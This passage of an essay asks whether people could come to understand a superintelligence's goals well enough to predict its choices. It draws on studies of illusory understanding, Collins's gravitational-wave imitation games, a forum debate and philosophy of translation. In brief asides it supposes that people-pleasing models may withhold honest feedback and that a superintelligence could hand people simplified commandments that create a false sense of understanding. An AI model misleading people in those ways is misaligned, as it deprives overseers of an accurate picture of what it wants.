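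Gray and Holyoak (2021) are less worried about single analogies. They note that a restaurant kitchen, unlike a cell, doesn't reproduce by splitting in two. They argue that comparing the two is still valuable if the teacher recognises the comparison's limits, because it draws attention to the most important relations. Spiro and colleagues would accept this for beginners. They were concerned about people who will later have to apply the idea to unfamiliar cases, as will anyone who must decide what to let a superintelligence do.

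### Why easy explanations feel complete

A person who knew which of her conclusions were shaky could ask for help with them. The evidence that people often don't know this begins with a 2002 experiment by the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil, described in *Understanding, fast and shallow*. Participants rated their understanding of how 48 things work, such as zips and can openers, from 1 to 7. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation.

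Rozenblit and Keil found that people rated their understanding lower after trying to write an explanation. They called the initial overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth. It was larger for mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta, so a general tendency to boast doesn't fully explain it. Mills and Keil (2004), in *Knowing the limits of one's understanding*, also found the illusion in second and fourth graders, for devices but not for procedures.

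One likely cause is that people mistake knowing what something does for knowing how it does it. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that "How does this work?" can be a request for operating instructions or for an account of the parts. Statements about goals can lead to a similar mistake. Someone told that a system wants people to be healthy has learned roughly what it is for, but may feel that she also knows how it would choose between two strange futures.

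Analogies can make people expect to understand a subject better. In *Analogies in Geology Textbooks May Create Illusions of Understanding*, Griffin, Jaeger and colleagues (2024) had 76 students read sentences about 28 ideas in geology and rate how well they expected to understand a short text about each. The average rating was 2.62 out of 5 without an analogy and 3.24 with one. Students who were more familiar with the everyday objects in the analogies expected to understand more of the geology.

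*Do Analogies in Geoscience Textbooks Inflate Judgments of Understanding?* (Griffin, Hildenbrand and Wiley, 2025) repeated the experiment with 61 students and 37 ideas. For example, students read that magma rises through denser rock, and half of them also read that oil does the same in salad dressing. The analogies raised the average rating of understanding from 2.96 to 3.45 and did not lower it for any idea.

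The researchers then put the same sentences back into textbook passages of about a thousand words and gave 54 other students a test on each passage. This time the analogies had no effect on confidence. They didn't improve test scores overall either, and on two of the six topics students who read analogies appeared to do worse. With or without analogies, students expected to get about 1.2 more questions right out of five than they did.

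The evidence that analogies inflate confidence is therefore good for single sentences but poor for long explanations. This agrees with the Dutch experiment on quantum computing, where readers of a metaphor felt no surer than readers of a plain explanation. These results are only partly reassuring, because people usually repeat the short version of an explanation. Griffin, Hildenbrand and Wiley cite a survey of 874 analogies in introductory geoscience materials, 81% of which didn't explain which parts correspond. In *Effects of instructional analogies on illusions of understanding in Introductory Geoscience*, Wiley, Griffin and colleagues report that explaining the correspondences and adding images improved both students' understanding and their ability to judge it.

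### Popular science and trust in one's own judgement

Easy language can have a similar effect without any analogy. Lisa Scharrer and three colleagues at the University of Münster gave people with no medical training articles about health claims, such as whether vitamins affect lifespan. Some were popular articles and others were digests for experts. The Psychologist reported that readers agreed more with claims from the popular articles, felt more confident in their understanding, and were less likely to say they needed to consult an expert. *Research has opened the debate on science communication in the post-truth era*, in Chemistry World, was sceptical because the study had only 73 participants and a moderate effect, in a field where many findings fail to replicate.

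This finding has held up fairly well. *A new dimension of simplified science communication* (Salzmann, Walther and Kaspar, 2025) lists studies that found the effect among students, the general public and working professionals, on subjects from medicine to climate policy. In the paper's own experiment, 179 people watched four animated summaries of research, either in plain language or in the language of a scientific abstract. Viewers found the plain versions more credible and felt better able to evaluate the research. Half the participants had first watched a video meant to counteract this bias, but it made no difference. Some researchers have found the opposite, that references and details of method make a text more credible.

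In earlier studies, warning readers that a topic is complex or controversial reduced the effect, but it persisted even when the source was obviously not credible, according to Scharrer, Bromme and Stadtler (2021) in *Information Easiness Affects Non-experts' Evaluation of Scientific Claims*. Their own study involved 43 students who firmly believed that humans cause climate change. Easy wording swayed these students only when a text agreed with that belief. Contrary claims seem to have reminded them how little they knew, much as a difficult text does. If explanations of an AI system's goals work the same way, people will be least careful with a simple account that tells them what they already hoped.

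AI systems now write many of the explanations that people read. The essay *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* predicts that this will worsen the illusion of understanding, because people tend to count what they can easily look up as knowledge, and may mistake a shallow explanation from an authoritative source for a deep one. This is an argument, not an experimental result. But an AI system can keep rewriting an explanation until it feels easy to the reader, and in Scharrer's and Salzmann's experiments, easier versions made people surer of their own judgement.

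### Confidence in the ranking test

Suppose someone describes the system that wants long lives free of disease as "like a devoted doctor". A reader can correctly infer from this that the system prefers treatment to neglect, and almost anything to an epidemic. But doctors also want their patients to wake up, so a reader who relies on the comparison will rank the world where everyone sleeps from the age of 20 lower than the system does.

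An overall score could hide this. Suppose a ranking test has 20 pairs of worlds, 16 that resemble ordinary medicine and four that resemble nothing in the reader's experience. Before the explanation, she guesses, gets half of each kind right, and says she is 50% sure of each answer. Afterwards, she gets 90% of the familiar pairs right but still only half of the strange ones, and says she is 80% sure of every answer. Her overall accuracy is (16 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.5) / 20 = 82%, so she looks slightly underconfident on average. But on the four strange pairs, her confidence is 30 percentage points too high, and a powerful system's most important choices are likely to resemble those pairs.

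These numbers are invented, and the pattern combines results from separate experiments. Gentner and Gentner didn't ask people how sure they were, and Griffin and his colleagues didn't sort their test questions by how well an analogy fitted them. The pattern would be easy to check by asking for a confidence level on each pair in the test and reporting the familiar and unfamiliar pairs separately.

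Letting the reader decide which pairs need checking would be risky. In *When Analogies Harm*, Wiley, Jaeger and colleagues (2018) asked students to judge how well they had understood several texts and compared these judgements with their test scores. Analogies could make students worse at telling which texts they had understood if they didn't base their judgements on how well they grasped the situation described.

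### How far questioning and feedback help

One objection is that these findings describe people who read an explanation once and then stop. Questioning does reduce overconfidence. Rozenblit and Keil's participants became less sure they understood a zip when they tried to explain it. Meyers et al. (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that trying to explain one thing also exposes the illusion of understanding unrelated things. A single hard question about the system's goal might therefore make a reader more cautious about every pair of worlds, including strange ones nobody thought to ask about.

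But the caution may not last. In some of Rozenblit and Keil's studies, people rated their understanding higher again after reading the expert's explanation, sometimes higher than at the start. Rozenblit and Keil took this as a sign that people had learned from the expert. Griffin and colleagues doubt it because their own students consistently overestimated what they had learned from expert texts. People may also lower their ratings for superficial reasons. Wilson and Marsh (2023) found that ratings fell most when people felt their explanation was incomplete, but this feeling correlated at only 0.33 with the number of parts and causal links they had described.

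Feedback on wrong answers should help more than a general sense of ignorance, provided it is honest, but models trained to please people may not give honest feedback. People may also reject feedback that is honest. Many students believe that a bulb uses up electric current. TIE Online, a website for teachers, describes a 1989 study by Dupin and Johsua in which many students kept this belief even after seeing that the current was the same on both sides of the bulb. They seem to have needed a better way to picture the current as well as the correct answer. Comparing it to a train on a circular track, which all moves at one speed and doesn't get used up on the way round, was more persuasive.

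The same approach might work for the devoted doctor. A reader who learns that the system ranks the sleeping world first could add a second comparison, with a clerk who records only years of life without disease. The clerk comparison shows why sleep doesn't matter, but clerks don't try to raise the numbers they record, so she still needs the doctor comparison to remember that the system will act. With both in mind, she would rank all five worlds correctly. More questions would reveal more gaps. For example, a world of ten billion people who live to 80 has more years of life in total than a world of one billion who live to 120, but fewer per person. Neither comparison shows which world the system would prefer.

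## A sociologist who learned to talk gravitational-wave physics

A reader who could ask questions for years might close most of these gaps. Harry Collins, a sociologist at Cardiff University, did something like this. In 1972 he began interviewing physicists who were looking for gravitational waves, tiny stretchings of space from events such as collisions between stars. From the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s he went to nearly all of their conferences and spent more time with them than with other sociologists. In *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics*, Collins (2016) recalls talking physics with them over coffee and dinner and doing a pretty good job of it, although he couldn't do a calculation, help build the apparatus or contribute to a paper.

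He called this ability interactional expertise, which means being able to talk about a field and make sound judgements in it without being able to practise it. People who reached this level with a superintelligence's goals could predict many of its choices even if they couldn't derive them.

### Seven questions and nine judges

Collins tested himself with an imitation game, in which a judge asks questions to find out who is pretending. Alan Turing based his test of machine intelligence on a game of this kind. A gravitational-wave physicist emailed seven technical questions to Collins and to another physicist in the field, with a go-between to hide who was who. Nine more gravitational-wave physicists then read both sets of answers, knowing that one set came from Collins. In *Studies of Expertise and Experience*, Collins (2016) reports that seven said they couldn't tell which set was his, and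 two thought his answers were the physicist's.

The rules helped him. Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, explain that they banned mathematical questions, left out personal ones (such as who had supervised the physicist's PhD) and edited the answers to remove obvious signs of style. But the questions still called for some understanding. One of them, quoted by the physicist Victor Rivelles (2006) in *Another hoax in physics?*, was whether two kinds of detector keep moving after a burst of waves has passed. One detector was a metal bar, and the other was an interferometer, which compares laser light from two long arms with mirrors at their ends. The bar keeps vibrating, like a bell, but the mirrors hang almost freely, so they don't keep oscillating at the frequencies that matter. Answering takes no calculation, but someone who knew only that both devices detect gravitational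 waves would have to guess.

Nature reported the result in 2006 under the headline "Sociologist fools physics judges". Rivelles and some other commentators wrote that seven judges had picked Collins, but *Faking it for physicists* (2006), a news agency's summary of the Nature report, reports, as Collins does, that seven were unsure. The test was small, and "unsure" is a weak verdict because a cautious judge may give it despite having a suspicion. The test also had only one physicist for comparison, so the result depended partly on how well that physicist wrote.

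### The 2015 test

The second test was better. In 2015 a physicist at Cardiff set eight new questions, and nine people answered them: Collins, three gravitational-wave physicists, three astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department, and two social scientists who knew Collins's work. Markers gave each answer 1 to 4 points, for a maximum of 32. They saw the answers in random order, so they couldn't follow one person's style from question to question.

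| Who answered | Average mark from four gravitational-wave physicists | Average mark from two social scientists new to the field | Mark from Collins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 19 | 23 |
| Astronomers and astrophysicists | 19 | 17 | 13 |
| Social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 19 | 11 |
| Collins | 25 | 20 | 28 |

The specialists gave Collins marks close to their colleagues' and well above the other physicists'. The marks he gave separated the specialists from everyone else, so he could recognise good answers as well as produce them. But he gave himself the highest mark, and when he checked, he found he had misjudged some of the physicists' answers.

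One question asked what noise the designers of the Einstein Telescope, a proposed detector, would avoid by building it underground and cooling it. Collins answered that the main reason for going underground was wind, which changes the density of the air and so its gravitational pull on the mirrors. A shallow tunnel would be enough to reduce this effect. But physicists had since concluded that wind mattered little and that the serious pull came from tiny seismic ripples in the ground, which a detector could escape only by going much deeper. Collins thought the physicists had got the question wrong, but after many enquiries he learned that his answer had been correct ten years earlier, when he was seeing them all the time.

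### Between reading and doing

Physics World's *Spot the physicist*, a review of Collins and Robert Evans's book *Rethinking Expertise*, describes the scale on which they place this kind of knowledge:

- **Beer-mat knowledge** is enough to answer a question in a pub quiz.
- **Popular understanding** comes from serious journalism and popular books.
- **Primary source knowledge** comes from reading the original research papers.
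- **Interactional expertise** comes from long conversation with specialists.
- **Contributory expertise** comes from doing the work, and lets a person add to the field.

Popular books on quantum mechanics therefore leave their readers two levels below Collins. Reading research papers wouldn't have been enough to bring him to his level either. In 1996 Joseph Weber, a pioneer of the field, published a paper linking gravitational waves he claimed to have detected with bursts of gamma rays. It looked like an important discovery. When Collins asked physicists about it, he found that he was the only person who had read it. They had stopped believing Weber's claims years before, but an outsider who only read the papers couldn't have known that.

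The astronomers' results in the 2015 test also suggest that Collins owed his score to the years of conversation, though three people are too few to settle the matter. The astronomer who did best told Collins that he had relied on seminars by gravitational-wave researchers, papers he had read for review committees, and semi-popular articles. That is far more than most lay readers will ever have, and he also had a career in physics, yet his group averaged 19 out of 32.

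An argument Collins had in 2000 with Barry Barish shows what he had learned by talking to physicists. Barish directed LIGO, the American project to build interferometers with arms four kilometres long. He told Collins that a 40-metre prototype had already brought noise down to the level the big machines needed, and that the longer arms would provide the rest of the required sensitivity. Collins, drawing on the views of a disaffected LIGO scientist, thought the prototype needed more research first. In a transcript that Collins and Evans reprint, Collins stops at this point and invites readers to work out what he said next. He tells them that if they can't, they have less expertise than he does, even if his clear explanation has made them feel they understand.

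Collins asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, a way of reusing the laser light that the big machines would depend on. Barish said it hadn't. He agreed that the new arrangement could bring its own noise, but he regarded this as hard, boring engineering and no threat to the design. Collins's challenge works for goals too. Someone who has just read a clear account of a system's goals could try to predict how the system would answer a good objection before seeing the answer.

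### Colour-blindness, perfect pitch and blindness

If conversation alone can teach this much, people should be able to talk convincingly about experiences they have never had, as long as they have spent enough time with people who have. Collins and his colleagues tested this with colour-blind people who pretended to see colours normally. Judges with normal colour vision couldn't tell them from people who did. Mind Hacks' *What do you need to do to be considered an expert?* (2008) quotes the researchers' explanation that colour-blind people have been immersed in the language of colour perceivers all their lives.

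Perfect pitch, the ability to name a note just from hearing it, is the opposite case. Most people lack it and rarely talk with anyone who has it, so they should be bad at pretending to have it. *Experiments with interactional expertise*, the paper on these tests, reports that judges could pick out pretenders who weren't well socialised in a group's language but not those who were. The difference was very large in a later experiment, where blind people passed as sighted 86% of the time, while sighted people passed as blind 13% of the time.

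*The Modified Imitation Game* (Arsal, Suss and colleagues, 2021) reports a less tidy result. Eight blind and eight sighted people described how they cross a street, once truthfully and once while pretending to belong to the other group. One blind participant, pretending to be sighted, described making eye contact with a driver who was about to turn. Judges read or heard the descriptions one at a time and couldn't ask questions, which should have made pretenders harder to catch. The researchers expected sighted judges to do no better than chance at spotting blind pretenders, but their performance was equivalent to an unbiased judge being right about 63% of the time. For blind judges spotting sighted pretenders, the equivalent figure was about 68%. So people who have spent their lives listening to a group may come close to talking like its members but still differ in ways the members notice.

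This is fairly encouraging for understanding a superintelligence's goals. Colour-blind people learn which colours others find similar or gaudy without seeing those colours, and a person might likewise learn what a system values without valuing it themselves. But colour-blind people learn this from a great many people who see colours, starting in childhood.

### Objections and Collins's replies

Physicists objected to the ban on mathematics. Orzel (2006), in *An Enthusiastic Amateur is Worse Than Any Pro*, asked why anyone should need a PhD to answer a few qualitative questions, when some of the best science writers have no science degree. He also reported that the judges liked Collins's answers because they contained no mathematics and thought the real physicist's jargon sounded like someone trying too hard to impress, which would mean that the first test partly measured style.

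Collins replies that physicists don't calculate when they make technical decisions together. He had watched committees make such decisions, including high-level ones at the US National Science Foundation, and their members just talked, at most discussing the results of calculations. The reviewer in Physics World put this to an experimental gravitational-wave physicist, who said mathematics was central to his work. The two claims are compatible, because a committee can rely on calculations that other people have already done.

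A question from 2015, about what happens to an interferometer's sensitivity if the laser is ten times as powerful, shows roughly the limits of learning through conversation. Someone can learn from conversation that more light reduces the noise at high frequencies and can increase it at low ones, where the light's pressure shakes the mirrors. To calculate that the high-frequency noise falls by a factor of about three, they need to know that it is inversely proportional to the square root of the power. They could memorise that rule, but they couldn't work out the corresponding one for a design nobody had discussed with them.

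Another worry is that someone could talk fluently about a field without understanding it. Collins replies that interactional expertise includes judgement, and that project managers and peer reviewers rely on it whenever they assess work they couldn't do themselves. The Physics World reviewer would rather have a paper on gravitational waves refereed by a physicist from a different field, who at least knows how to handle data and instruments. The 2015 marks are some evidence against the reviewer's view. Collins later had two physicists from another university mark the answers, and one of them gave the specialists 19, the astronomers 18 and the social scientists 19. But refereeing also involves checking the work, which the test left out. When Collins once tried to work out some principles of data analysis himself, he ended up arguing heatedly with the physicists, and Collins and Evans call the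 attempt futile and perhaps misguided. Collins also didn't think his argument with Barish entitled him to a say in the design of LIGO.

Some philosophers doubt that people can understand a practice unless they have a body that could take part in it. Hubert Dreyfus argued that computers couldn't be intelligent without bodies like ours. Douglas Lenat, an AI researcher, answered with the case of Madeleine, a woman who was severely disabled from birth but spoke fluently. By Collins's account, Dreyfus and Evan Selinger responded that Madeleine still had a body with a front and a back, and could build on that. Collins thinks this concedes most of the point, since it means a very minimal body is enough.

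In *Interactional expertise as a third kind of knowledge* (2004), Collins argues that there would be no language of tennis if nobody had a body that could play it, but that one person who has never held a racket can learn the language from players. Collins and Evans went further and conjectured that such a person could become indistinguishable from a player in any test that used only words. They have since qualified this, because some conditions present from birth affect how the brain develops. They also admit that the conjecture is hard to test, because someone who fails may not have talked to enough players, and someone who passes may have picked up some of the practice.

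### Learning goals from a tutor

Collins needed about ten years of intense contact, much of it on aeroplanes and at conference dinners. A superintelligence that wanted to teach someone its goals could talk with her every day, find out what she had misunderstood and correct it as often as necessary, so she might reach Collins's level much sooner than he did.

It would be hard to know whether someone had understood a superintelligence's goals. The physicists who judged Collins could do the physics, and there were enough of them that nobody had to take one person's word for the result. No comparable group of people would exist to judge an understanding of a superintelligence's goals. Educated outsiders couldn't replace them, because the social scientists who were new to gravitational waves gave every group between 17 and 20, which barely distinguished the groups. A ranking test scored against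 the system's behaviour would at least require no experts.

The student would also be learning from only one speaker. Collins could take a dissatisfied scientist's doubts about noise to the director of the project and hear his reply. He discovered his mistake about underground detectors because other people's answers disagreed with his, and because he could ask physicists and compare papers from 2000 and 2011. If the student's picture of the system's goals went out of date in the same way, she would have only the system to tell her.

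## Whether people stand to a superintelligence as chimpanzees stand to people

Collins had the same kind of brain as the physicists who taught him. A chimpanzee would learn nothing about gravitational waves from ten years of physics conferences. If the gap between people and a superintelligence is like the gap between chimpanzees and people, even a patient tutor may be unable to teach people the superintelligence's goals.

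### The ladder of species

In the comments under *AI risk*, a user called Shmi argued that an amoeba can never comprehend a fish, a fish can never comprehend a chimpanzee, and a chimpanzee can never comprehend a person. Shmi saw no sign that this series stops with people, and concluded that people shouldn't expect to comprehend whatever comes next. Shmi compared this reasoning with the Copernican principle, the assumption that humans have no special place in the universe. Shmi also thought that goals seem to grow more complex at each step, and saw no reason for that to stop.

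TheOtherDave, who had proposed the ranking test, replied that if the AI uses something to choose among possible worlds, it should be able to teach a person to choose a little more as it does, whether people call that thing a goal or "fleem". Shmi thought the AI couldn't even describe the worlds in human language, and that "goals" and "ethics" might describe what guides it as poorly as "sex" and "groom" would describe human goals and ethics.

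Shmi also recalled a musician friend who came to Shmi's PhD defence and knew most of the words but found most of the sentences meaningless. Another user, EHeller, replied that the words stood for mathematics the friend had never learned, and that with a glossary anyone could follow many defences in less mathematical subjects. The friend lacked training, which is a much smaller obstacle than the one facing the chimpanzee. Shmi agreed that ten years of work might close part of the gap.

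*What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?* (Wolpert, 2022) gives a statistical version of the ladder. No other species that has ever lived has had all the mental abilities needed to understand physical reality in full, since none could understand even the science that people already have. Under Laplace's law of succession, a rule for estimating probabilities, if all n past cases were alike, the chance that the next one will be like them is (n + 1)/(n + 2). With a billion species, the chance that people are an exception is about one in a billion.

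Wolpert calls this argument crude, and it has a serious flaw. No other species has written a sentence or proved a theorem, so the same rule would put the odds against people doing either at a billion to one. Other species show what minds can do without writing and mathematics, which is weak evidence about minds that have both. The same objection applies to Shmi's ladder.

There may be no single scale of intelligence on which to rank chimpanzees, people and a superintelligence. *On the absurdity of g* (2016) gives the example of Clark's nutcrackers, birds that remember where they hid thousands of seeds half a year earlier. Animal minds have many separate specialities, and no such scale puts a nutcracker above or below a bat. This makes it harder to extrapolate from chimpanzees and people to a superintelligence, but it offers little comfort, because a superintelligence would outperform people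 in nearly every speciality.

### What people have that chimpanzees lack

In the longest reply to Shmi, a now-anonymous user whom others called hen argued that people and the AI would both have language, which chimpanzees lack. Hen found it implausible that the two would never reach a common understanding, given unlimited time to talk. Shmi answered that language might be only one more step, and that the AI might use a "meta-language" that is to English what English is to grunts.

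Unlike chimpanzees' grunts, human language lets people define new words using old ones, discuss things that aren't present, and write down what they can't remember. Today's language models also learn from human writing, so they and their users start with a large shared vocabulary. That vocabulary might not be able to describe everything a superintelligence cares about, but people could at least use it to start a conversation with one.

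A user called pragmatist noted that the ability to explain oneself to simpler minds seems to grow with intelligence. A fish can't explain its goals to an amoeba, but people can get simple goals across to a chimpanzee, and dog owners can teach a dog what they like and dislike. A superintelligence might therefore be far better at explaining itself than people are. Pragmatist didn't know whether this would outweigh the trend suggesting that people won't understand, and distrusted extrapolating from either one.

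The two trends might combine as they do for dogs. A dog can learn that its owner hates chewed shoes, but no owner can explain to it why a vet is about to give it an injection. Good teaching helps the dog predict everyday matters but not what the vet will do. Shmi gave a similar example of fish in a lake that people keep clean. The fish might conclude that people share their goals, and they would predict people's behavior correctly as long as people had no other use for the lake.

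A very good explainer could also give people a false sense of understanding. Shmi imagined the AI giving people a simplified set of commandments that they would mistake for an incredible feat of philosophy. Armok_GoB, another commenter, thought it could at least prove to people that following such a code was a good idea, much as people train pets to do useful jobs whose purpose the pets never learn. Someone who knew only the code would know how the AI wanted her to act, but could be quite wrong about how the AI itself would act.

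### Complex means and simple ends

The analogy with chimpanzees also assumes that a cleverer agent wants more complicated things. A commenter called nshepperd offered another explanation for why cleverer animals seem to. Intelligence lets an animal pursue more subgoals, and natural selection usually changes a species' goals by adding to them. An AI that people build has no such history, so its goals needn't grow more complex as it gets cleverer. hen argued that if intelligence is skill at reaching goals, more intelligence makes an agent's plans harder to follow but doesn't directly change its terminal goals.

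Shmi expected terminal goals to change as an agent learns more. Some people set out to serve God, stop believing, and end up wanting to do good. According to hen, such people may have wanted to do good all along and mistaken serving God for their terminal goal. If so, someone who knew their real goal could have predicted the change, but on Shmi's account even a perfect description of their first goal would have become outdated.

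The reply from nshepperd is outdated in assuming that developers write the goals in. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out that nobody writes a blueprint for how a neural network does its job. Developers train the network by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers to improve its performance. This training could add one preference on top of another, much as natural selection did. A superintelligence could still have a simple goal, but the people who trained it couldn't count on that.

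Armok_GoB thought it obvious that a superintelligence would have some concepts that people lack, and asked whether its utility function would refer to them. A paperclip maximiser might run its factories using physics that no person could follow, and "it wants paperclips" would still be a good account of its terminal goal. But if a superintelligence wanted to maximise some quantity that only it could recognise, people would learn almost nothing about which worlds it preferred from a sentence naming that quantity.

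### The translation argument

If English can express every thought an AI can have, no such quantity exists. In the comments under *AI risk*, hen tried to prove that it can. The proof divides the sentences of the AI's language into Q, those that English can express, and P, those that it can't. The argument has three premises.

1. Translation is transitive. If language A translates into B, and B into C, then A translates into C.
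2. If a sentence has no translation into another language, nothing in that other language expresses the same thought.
3. An AI first learns language from people, and afterwards only from people or from earlier versions of itself.

No sentence in P can be translated into Q. If one could, then by the first premise it would also translate into English, since everything in Q does, and that contradicts the definition of P. So by the second premise, nothing in Q expresses what a sentence in P means. By the third premise, the AI starts with only Q, so it has no way to reach P and will never have a thought that it couldn't put into English.

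The argument allows translations of any length. An AI could explain one sentence with novels, encyclopedias and interpretive dances, and hen also allowed it to spend centuries shaping human culture to get its meaning across. Even so, hen wasn't very confident that the argument was sound.

Armok_GoB objected that the first premise fails for anyone with a finite memory. Suppose the AI's concepts come in levels, each defined in terms of the one below, and moving down a level makes an explanation 1,000 times longer. Each step is a perfectly good translation, but after three steps one sentence has become a billion, or about 100,000 long books. Armok_GoB imagined 100 levels, which would make the explanation 1000^100 = 10^300 times longer. An English translation would exist in principle, but no person could read it. In reply, hen said that this was only a practical problem, and that a superintelligence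 is good at solving those. But the people who have to decide whether to trust the system still need a translation short enough to read.

The third premise has a different weakness. People can form new words from language they already know, but they also name patterns they notice. A child learns "red" by looking at red things and couldn't learn it from a definition. An AI that could examine vastly more data might notice and name a pattern that no person would ever find. Armok_GoB suggested that an explanation of such a word might be a list of 10^20 recordings, each 1,000 hours long and rated for how much of the quality it contains.

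An AI that couldn't explain a word even to itself could still check whether the word was nonsense by testing whether it was useful. People can't say how they recognise their friends' faces, but they know the ability is real because they keep getting the names right. An AI could likewise test whether two copies of itself applied the word to the same new cases, and whether the word helped it predict anything.

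A user called Jiro objected that, by the same reasoning, an AI that started with English could never learn French. This objection fails if English can express everything in French, as hen believed it could, given enough words. Shmi raised a version that is harder to answer, asking how our ancestors got from grunts to English if nobody can get from Q to P. In reply, hen said that grunts weren't a language, so the argument didn't apply to them. But this implies that minds can acquire a language without translating it from an earlier one, as every child does. An AI that already speaks English might be able to acquire another language the same way.

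The philosopher Hernández Iglesias argues in *Esquemas y rudimentos*, in a related objection, that the principle that no two languages can be mutually untranslatable conflicts with any account of how people learn languages and how languages evolve. The translation argument therefore fails to show that P is empty. However, an AI that learned to speak from people would still have far more to say to them than people have to say to chimpanzees.

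### Davidson, Nagel and the nine-year-olds

The philosopher Donald Davidson had already defended a position similar to hen's but more careful. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual schemes*, he identified a conceptual scheme, or way of dividing up the world, with a set of languages that can be translated into one another. Two radically different schemes would then be two languages that can't be translated into each other, and he argued that this idea makes little sense. If we can't interpret any of a creature's noises, it is hard to say what evidence would show that they are speech.

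*On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (Davidson, 1973) also considers whether translation is transitive. Suppose that people can translate Saturnian and Saturnians can translate Plutonian, but enough small differences add up that nobody can translate Plutonian into English. This seems to describe a language beyond human reach, but people would need some way to know that the Saturnians were translating Plutonian. A Saturnian might seem to say so, but people would then have reason to doubt their translation of Saturnian.

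An AI could be in the Saturnian's position: it could speak good English and report that some of its thoughts don't fit into English. With the AI, though, people could test the report. Suppose it sorted 1,000 metal parts into two piles using a word it couldn't explain, and within a year every part in the first pile broke and none in the second did. People would have good evidence that the word meant something, though they still couldn't sort the next part themselves.

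In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), the philosopher Thomas Nagel replied to Davidson with the example of people who have a permanent mental age of nine. They can talk and think, but they will never understand Maxwell's equations, which describe electricity and magnetism. Nagel imagined a world where they are the only people. If one of them suspected that there were truths none of them could ever grasp, another could object, as Davidson might, that the idea made no sense, but the first would still be right. Ordinary adults could be in the same position compared with a higher kind of mind, whether or not such a mind exists.

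Nagel's example of people with a permanent mental age of nine is a better comparison for people and a superintelligence than the chimpanzee is, because nine-year-olds and adults share a language. It also suggests that people could understand more of a superintelligence's goals than the chimpanzee comparison implies. Suppose a woman with a mental age of nine has a sister who is a physicist. She can learn that her sister wants to find out how gravity works, and that her sister would be delighted if her experiment succeeded and miserable if her laboratory burned down. She would rank those outcomes correctly, but she could only guess which of two new theories her sister would rather work on.

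### Limits in principle

In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), the philosopher Colin McGinn named the kind of limit that Nagel described. He called a mind cognitively closed to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts can never extend to grasping it. Closure depends on the kind of mind, so monkeys may be able to grasp something that rats can't, and people something that monkeys can't. Closure doesn't make the property any less real or natural. McGinn believed that people are cognitively closed to whatever property of the brain produces consciousness.

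If a superintelligence's goal depended on a property of this kind, no explanation could make people understand the goal. But closure is very hard to diagnose, since a problem that people can't solve looks much like one they haven't solved yet. In 1800, for example, nobody could explain why the sun shines, though people later worked it out. People can also get surprisingly far with concepts they can't form in the usual way. For example, some colour-blind people have passed as having normal colour vision.

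Wolpert thinks the missing ideas could be very basic. A paramecium, a single-celled organism, can't understand the answer to any question about physics, or even conceive of a question. People may lack some other tool that is just as necessary for understanding reality. As a sign of this, he notes that all human mathematics consists of finite strings of symbols from a finite alphabet, as does human language. It would be remarkably lucky if a tool that developed for conversation among early humans could describe everything. An ant that could reason only about scent trails might also believe that its reasoning could describe everything.

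Wolpert admits that his essay is itself a string of symbols, so if he is right, his argument may be missing something. He compares this to mathematicians trusting their proofs even though Gödel showed that their systems can't prove their own consistency. People can write about infinitely long sentences, but in Wolpert's view they only refer to them with finite ones.

The worry that people, like chimpanzees, might be unable to express some ideas at all is less troubling for an AI's goals than for physics. A superintelligence that ran on an ordinary digital computer would store everything it knew, including its goals, as finite strings of symbols. Someone could therefore print its goals out, though the printout might be far too long for anyone to understand.

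In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argues that people are universal explainers, able to understand anything that can be understood. He compares them to universal computers. Once a computer can do a certain basic set of operations, it can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory. Deutsch thinks human thought passed a similar threshold, which chimpanzees never reached. A superintelligence might think faster and remember more, but people can make up for both with tools, so he sees no higher level of understanding for it to reach.

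Deutsch's argument explains why the series of species might stop with people, though Shmi thought nobody could justify stopping it there. The argument depends heavily on the condition "given enough time and memory". A person with a pencil, doing one operation a second, would need about 32 million years to repeat one second of work by a computer that does a million billion operations a second. Armok_GoB made a similar point with a planet's worth of paper and an immortal clerk. The clerk could work out what the AI would choose without learning what it wanted, since carrying out the steps of a program doesn't require understanding it.

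### Ideas with no short version

Memory limits matter less if people can understand an idea one piece at a time. EHeller said he couldn't recite *Moby-Dick* but had understood it. A reader of a long book remembers a short summary of each chapter rather than the full text. If each round of summarizing reduces ten pages to one, five rounds reduce 100,000 pages to a single page.

A commenter called The_Duck raised the possibility that some useful ideas take 100,000 pages to write down, that nobody can understand any page without keeping most of the others in mind, and that no shorter version exists. A person could read the pages in about 14 months, at two minutes a page and eight hours a day. But by page 60,000 she would need details from nearly all the earlier pages, and she would have forgotten them. Such an idea is a hard case for both sides because it could be written out in full in plain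 English and still be beyond any human reader.

A system's goal could be a utility function over possible worlds, each with some number of yes-or-no features, such as whether people are awake and whether they are healthy. The table gives how many numbers it takes to state that function exactly.

| Features | Each feature counts separately | Pairs of features matter too | Every combination has its own value |
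|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 55 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 20 | 210 | 1,048,576 |
| 30 | 30 | 465 | 1,073,741,824 |

If each feature counts separately, a popular explanation can list them one by one, such as "it likes health, and it dislikes crowding." If pairs matter, the explanation needs exceptions, such as "it likes people to be awake, but only if they are healthy." If every combination has its own unrelated value, no summary is possible, and even someone who had memorised the values of all but one of the billion worlds could not work out the value of the last.

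A system is unlikely to have a goal with no pattern, because it couldn't have learned such a goal from examples. Ayonrinde and Jaburi explain that networks handle new cases by picking up regularities in their training data, and that these regularities also make a shorter description possible. A goal that a system can apply in situations it has never encountered must therefore have some pattern. But that pattern could have ten million parts, which a computer could easily store but a person couldn't hold in mind.

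Making a description shorter doesn't always make it easier to understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the example of a compressed computer file, which contains the same information as the original in less space but is usually no easier to read. To explain its goal to people, a superintelligence would have to find a description that was short and used ideas they had or could learn.

### Accurate or comprehensible

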